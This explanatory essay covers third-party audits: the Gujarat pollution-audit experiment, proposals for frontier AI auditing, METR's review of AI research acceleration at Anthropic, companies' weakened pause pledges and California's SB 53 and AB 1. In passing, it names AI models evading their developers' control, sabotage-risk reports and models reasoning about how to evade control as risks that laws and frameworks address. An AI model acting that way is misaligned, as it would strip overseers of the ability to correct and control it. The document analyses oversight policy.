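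Even constant inspection does not help much if the inspectors cannot judge the plan. USDA has inspectors at every meat and poultry plant it regulates. But according to a government review that Coglianese and Lazer cite, they lacked expertise in bacterial contamination, so they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

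A regulator needs expensive experts to do better. HSE charges operators for the time it spends on their safety cases, which helps pay for its specialists. The American offshore regulator has had trouble hiring engineers because oil companies pay them much more.

The power to reject a plan before work starts gives a regulator leverage, since the firm loses money while it waits. The regulator also needs enough staff to review plans quickly. German supervisors had this power over banks' risk models and delayed approval until they were satisfied, but the approved models still understated risk.

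Regulators therefore need to check results after giving approval. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's predictions with the number of borrowers who later default. USDA set limits for Salmonella and tested the meat, in addition to requiring plans. After the reform, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Since so many of the plans had serious gaps, the testing may have caused much of the drop, but without a control group nobody can separate its effect from that of the plans.

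Regulators cannot check a plan against disasters in the same way, because disasters are rare. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests collecting data on near misses, such as a gas leak that does not ignite. Near misses may not be linked closely enough to disasters to be a basis for legal limits, but the data can help a regulator see whether firms' plans are working. The American offshore regulator has set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Confidentiality matters because some workers in the industry fear reprisals for speaking up.

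The National Academies also conclude that there is too little systematic research to say which type of rule works best in which conditions. They warn that a regulator should expect less from compulsory plans if it cannot enforce them or firms cannot write good ones. In that case, a simple prescriptive rule that any inspector can check may prevent more harm.

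## Can auditors chosen and paid by a firm be trusted?

Auditors often fail to report bad news about a firm that can replace them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. When researchers chose and paid the auditors instead, and had other people repeat some of the measurements, false reports fell by about 80 percent and the factories polluted less.

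Regulators rely on third-party audits when they lack the staff to visit every plant or the expertise to judge every safety plan. But the firm under audit usually picks and pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $50,000 a year from a client and could keep that client for four more years by filing favourable reports. Reporting a serious violation puts $200,000 in fees at risk, and more if other firms hear about it. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest only if it expects to lose more by lying, for example by losing its licence. This conflict of interest may be one reason outside certification had no measurable effect in the American chemical industry, though nobody has tested that.

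### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so an audit firm may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that files false reports can lose its certification.

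*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. At the lower price, many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

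The researchers, who also ran the Gujarat experiment on extra inspections, randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a reformed audit system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these plants' business, repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
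4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

One reading in five was rechecked, so an auditor who made up the results of ten visits would have had about an 11 percent chance of escaping every recheck. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

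### How far false reports and pollution fell

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors'. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum.

| Share of readings | Ordinary system: auditors | Ordinary system: repeat measurements | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: repeat measurements |
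|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

When the measurements were repeated, 59 percent exceeded the limit for particles, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. If the auditors' readings had bunched just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, the repeat measurements would have bunched there too. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported, apparently because auditors who had not measured anything wrote down a figure that was legal but not suspiciously good.

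Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform cut this to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, that reduction would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, but the average in the repeat measurements was 191, so a plant could make that cut and still be far over the limit.

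This helps explain why the share of legal readings rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group also account for part of the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

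Honest audits could change behaviour because the regulator was able to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants.

### Which parts of the reform worked?

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers expected them to depend on one another. If a regulator assigned auditors at random but left the fee at $480, auditors would still lose money by doing the work properly. A higher fee would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, or secretly pay one without anyone rechecking the results.

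There is some evidence on two parts of the reform, the bonuses for accuracy and the rechecks. When the bonuses began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. No group of plants had the rest of the reform without the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors under the ordinary system also reported more accurately after a recheck at one of their plants, which suggests that the risk of getting caught mattered.

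A regulator who copies only one part therefore cannot count on the same result. A permanent system would also need a new source of money, since the researchers raised the common fund themselves. A levy on all audited firms could provide that money without letting any firm decide what its own auditor earns.

### What would an AI auditor check?

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders who assess AI companies today mostly work with public information and products. When a company gives them more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes audits in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with relevant standards.

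It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly judge a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
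| 3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would need access to the model's internals and training records, and to the company's staff, internal decisions and allocation of computing power. Some auditors could read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire when a model or its safeguards change, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

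To protect independence, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also bind those organisations.

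The lack of agreed standards for AI audits may be harder to fix than the way auditors are paid. An auditor in Gujarat compares a measured concentration with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. No similar limit exists for the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A legislature can require an audit of something narrower, as New York City does for bias in hiring software. For catastrophic risks, auditors often have to use the company's own policy as the standard, so a company with a weak policy can still pass.

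Repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy also work only if two competent auditors would reach roughly the same answer when examining the same thing. With AI, they may disagree widely even if both are careful.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment of an AI company so far shows both problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Faster progress could leave less time to find and fix dangers in each new model.

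METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, but didn't request or receive access to the models themselves. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities.

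METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main analysis of test scores gave a figure of 1.9, and other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

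Anthropic's own policy sets a similar warning threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, interpreted it to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

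In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Although this is also below 2, METR suggested that a description such as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

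In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

An estimate just under a threshold resembles the audit results in Gujarat, but one estimate can't establish a pattern, and METR could question the public wording only because Anthropic had shared the private version. The dispute also shows the problem with an imprecise standard. Anthropic had written the standard itself, and whether it had passed the threshold of 2 depended on which past period and which measure of progress one used.

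Outsiders cannot check METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. The redactions also suit the company, because the same details are commercially valuable. METR could at least disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

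These terms were better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of that review, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

### Is an unpaid evaluator independent?

METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it did not have the incentive to lie that fees gave auditors in Gujarat. It did receive free use of the company's AI models for the work. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

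An evaluator that needs a company's confidential data can face a similar conflict, because it may lose access if it criticises the company too harshly. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

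Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. The review shows that METR will report findings a company may not welcome, but the objection about authority still stands. In Gujarat, the auditors sent their readings to a regulator that could close the plant. METR could not order Anthropic to do anything, and it could not publish the evidence that might have persuaded someone with that power to act. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report.

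### California's AB 1

A California bill, AB 1, would have the state choose the evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December and summarises it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

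The strictest duties would apply to large frontier developers, which spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside these companies. Developers in general would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's emergency services office could issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

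The bill would also lower the threshold for frontier AI models to 10²⁵ calculations in training, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Having the state assign evaluators would fix one of the main faults of the old Gujarat system, because a company could no longer replace an evaluator for reporting bad news. It would also fix the weakness Gyges identified in METR's position, since Anthropic can end its voluntary arrangement with METR but could not opt out of a law. Whether AB 1 would work as well as the Gujarat reform would depend on who pays the evaluators and whether anyone repeats some of their work.

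Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects critics to call it regulatory capture, in which the largest companies use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. He replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because its meaningful restrictions apply only to leading developers. The spending threshold supports his reply, though crossing it might still be expensive for a growing company.

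Finding enough good evaluators seems a more serious problem. METR needed about 28 person-weeks to study a single question at one company. Embedded evaluators would have to cover many more risks at several companies and keep up as the models changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality. If the state hired from the same small community as the developers, assigning evaluators would not remove the social ties and job offers that worry METR's critics.

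Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. More people would also see its secrets, and developers could reasonably worry about leaks, especially of security weaknesses or methods that would help competitors.

The state could give the regulator the full report and the public a shorter one, which would limit these leaks and avoid the problem with METR's redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for some audits. But the regulator would need its own experts to judge the evidence, and clear limits on what it would accept. Without such limits, an evaluator could confirm that a developer had assessed its model for catastrophic risk but have no agreed basis for telling the developer to stop.

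## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of their less demanding promises, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety policies. The most demanding promise was to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped that promise. Most research on these promises scores what companies publish, so it is better evidence about their documents than about their conduct.

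### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

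The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. But the White House created no way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Nobody could fine a company for breaking a commitment, and the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had broken one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frontier safety frameworks explaining how they would identify severe risks and what they would do if they could not reduce those risks enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had published one. Six others had made the promise but had not published a framework, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

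Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, and the company itself usually makes that judgment. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was first published in September 2023 and consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards. An older version let the company deploy a model only if its abilities were well below the threshold for stronger safeguards or those safeguards were in place. Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could change the policy.

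### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for answers in material the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

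The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero and none got full marks, and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that is too high to be consistent with eleven zeros and no full marks.) A company that got zero could still have protected its weights, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own.

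That excuse does not apply to the second-lowest score, 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward scheme is useless if nobody knows about it. Eight companies got zero on this measure.

Some high scores are just as misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, but half the companies passed automatically because they had no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step towards a vague commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

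The pattern resembles that in the chemical industry, where firms seemed to follow a voluntary code most readily when it served their own interests. All 16 AI companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The gap may be a selection effect, since large developers have more staff to write safety documents and get more press attention.

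The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done, especially anything they would not have done otherwise. They also want future commitments to specify what counts as keeping them. The carmakers' promise to fit automatic brakes did this well.

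### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than wording such as "we may consider".

The table compares the median framework with an imaginary one that combines the best element from every company.

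| Part of the framework | Median score | Best elements combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

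A company could triple the typical score by copying its competitors, and some of the steps it could copy require no scientific breakthrough. For example, G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal risk committee, though SaferAI helped write its framework. NVIDIA promises regular emergency drills. The South Korean company Naver says it will test a model again every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

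But even the combined framework would score only 54 percent, because some elements are weak or missing at every company. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others may be able to lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

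The frameworks did better on decisions about whether a model may go ahead. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how the company makes these decisions. However, a clear procedure does not always limit a company's leaders. OpenAI has a well-defined safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can decide without the group's participation.

These scores measure what a framework mentions, not whether it would work. A company could earn points for having a threshold that is too high to catch anything dangerous. The criteria also describe an ideal that no AI company has reached, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another rating, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. AI Lab Watch covered a wider range of company behaviour, and Meta's framework was more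 explicit than Google DeepMind's on some points.

Companies can also ignore their own written commitments. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. A draft of the framework had set specific limits for dangerous abilities, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of hacking skills. The final framework, released in August, left those limits out.

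### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
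| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company got better than a D+ for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. Meta's overall grade improved from the previous edition, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell.

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The four companies have also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

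Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. It argued that users can add the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is safer than a few companies deciding in private. The letter grades should therefore be treated as informed opinion. The evidence that pause pledges have changed does not depend on the grades, and Anthropic has openly described and defended its own change.

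### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and its change log makes its record easier to follow than its competitors'. The table shows the main changes.

| Date | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Better tracking of whether the company follows the policy | Time allowed between rounds of safety tests rises from three months to six |
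| March 2025 | A threshold for helping state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction | |
| May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Public safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside review of some reports | Pledge to pause |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
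| July 2026 | Public risk reports must show where Anthropic removed material | Anthropic must share the full report with at least 200 employees, no longer with all staff who have regular clearance |

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy described. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous. It concluded that it needed to monitor its compliance better, but also that its rules should be more flexible.

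Anthropic has kept other promises. In May 2025, it activated the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That month, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. By its own assessment, it met this goal in October, three months early.

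The pledge to pause was more important than any of these. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule required Anthropic to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The February rewrite replaced this rule with more flexible responses.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that judged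 protection against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible". The company had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but those in the United States had prioritised competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the missing safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's published safety goals are not binding, and the company grades its own progress towards them.

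Much less is public about the other companies' revisions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's first one. When Stelling and colleagues examined these frameworks, both already gave the companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for highly capable models without committing to them, and Google DeepMind described measures it "may include" once a model crossed a threshold for misuse. Google DeepMind's framework also covered a wider range of dangers than most, including manipulation of users and models that might reason about how to evade control. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted both companies among those that had retreated from pausing.

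### Is it pointless to pause alone?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also warns in its policy that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation.

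This argument depends on two things: how much more careful the pausing company is than its competitors, and how they react. Suppose four developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very dangerous system. The careful one would cause a catastrophe 10 percent of the time if it came first, and each of the others 40 percent of the time. The overall risk is

¼ × 10% + ¾ × 40% = 32.5%.

If the careful developer leaves the race and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 40 percent.

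But the others may slow down with one fewer competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race between identical teams, cutting the number of hostile teams from five to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 percent. In the example with four developers, the remaining three would have to reduce their own risk from 40 to below 32.5 percent for the careful one's departure to make the world safer. Nobody knows how real companies would respond. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing that it is the careful one, though it got the best scores in both the framework study and the AI Safety Index.

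Pausing is less drastic than leaving the race. A company could also make a promise that binds it only if its competitors make the same one, as in Han and colleagues' model. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry would need an arrangement like this, with a way to check compliance and punish companies that cheat, but no such arrangement exists among AI developers.

### A threshold and a delay in November 2026

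One of the thresholds that survived the February rewrite concerns AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. The company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that an earlier version of the filing warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. A document published the day before the announcement said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. This is compatible with the announcement, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

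Anthropic had clarified the definition of this threshold in April and revised it again in July. Four months later, it declared that it had met the revised threshold, which eases the suspicion that it changed the definition to avoid meeting it. It may still have been slow to do so, since METR thought its models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Where the company made the announcement also matters, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so a statement in a securities filing carries more risk than the same statement in a blog post.

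On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

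Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its pledge to do so, even though its competitors had not slowed down. This weakens the claim that a company cannot stop by itself, at least for a few weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, though other information could have contributed. Nolan also notes that the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, had been criticising it more and more. Public pressure may therefore have partly replaced the old pledge as a reason to pause.

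However, Anthropic chose when to pause, for how long, and what would count as enough progress. Its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it is equally free to continue. The old pledge would have been most useful when the company's leaders wanted to continue.

### Do promises that companies can rewrite still help?

Anthropic reasonably argues that its policy achieved something. The policy made the stronger safeguards a condition for releasing new models, so the company built more accurate filters to block dangerous questions and answers about biology. Some competitors now use similar filters. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since required safety frameworks, and lawmakers could draw on documents that companies had already written and tested.

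Most of the evidence for this account comes from Anthropic, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the promises. Companies might have built the filters anyway to avoid lawsuits or a scandal. But legislators are unlikely to have arrived at the same basic design independently, and they can more easily require something that several companies already do.

The timing of Anthropic's rewrite supports the less favourable view. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level research work, the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research. Two weeks later, it published the new policy. Anthropic explained that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. That is more honest than waiting until a model reached them, but it also removed the pledge to pause just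 as the pledge was becoming more likely to matter.

Companies can weaken their safety promises without acting in bad faith. The people who wrote the first policy in 2023 may have expected governments and competitors to join them, and they could not foresee how hard the thresholds would be to measure. Some revisions also corrected mistakes that a rigid policy would have kept in place. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Anthropic at least publishes marked-up copies of most revisions and gives its reasons.

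A company could make its promises more credible by giving up some of its power to change them. For example, it could announce revisions several months before they take effect, or require an outside body to approve any weakening. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by letting its trust approve the outside reviewers, though the company still chooses the candidates. With a delay of even three months, the old pledge to pause would still have applied in May 2026, when a company under competitive pressure might have found it hard to keep.

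## Which AI developers and dangers do the new laws cover?

The new AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois apply mainly to the few companies that train the largest models. They cover disasters that could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The European Union's rules cover more models and give officials more power. An incident in July 2026 tested California's definitions, and the state concluded that the company involved had no duty to report it.

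### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need

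6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ calculations,

which is below the threshold. If the developer then spent another 5 × 10²⁵ calculations on refining the model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply, because later training counts too.

Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about certain serious incidents. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

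A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

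A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

1. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
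3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Because the damage must come from a "single incident," ten separate cyberattacks that each cost $200 million would be too small to count, even though together they would do $2 billion of damage.

### A duty to keep promises of any quality

SB 53 makes part of a company's internal policy legally binding. If a large developer commits in its framework to running a certain test before every release, it breaks the law by skipping the test and can be fined. By contrast, nobody could enforce the White House commitments.

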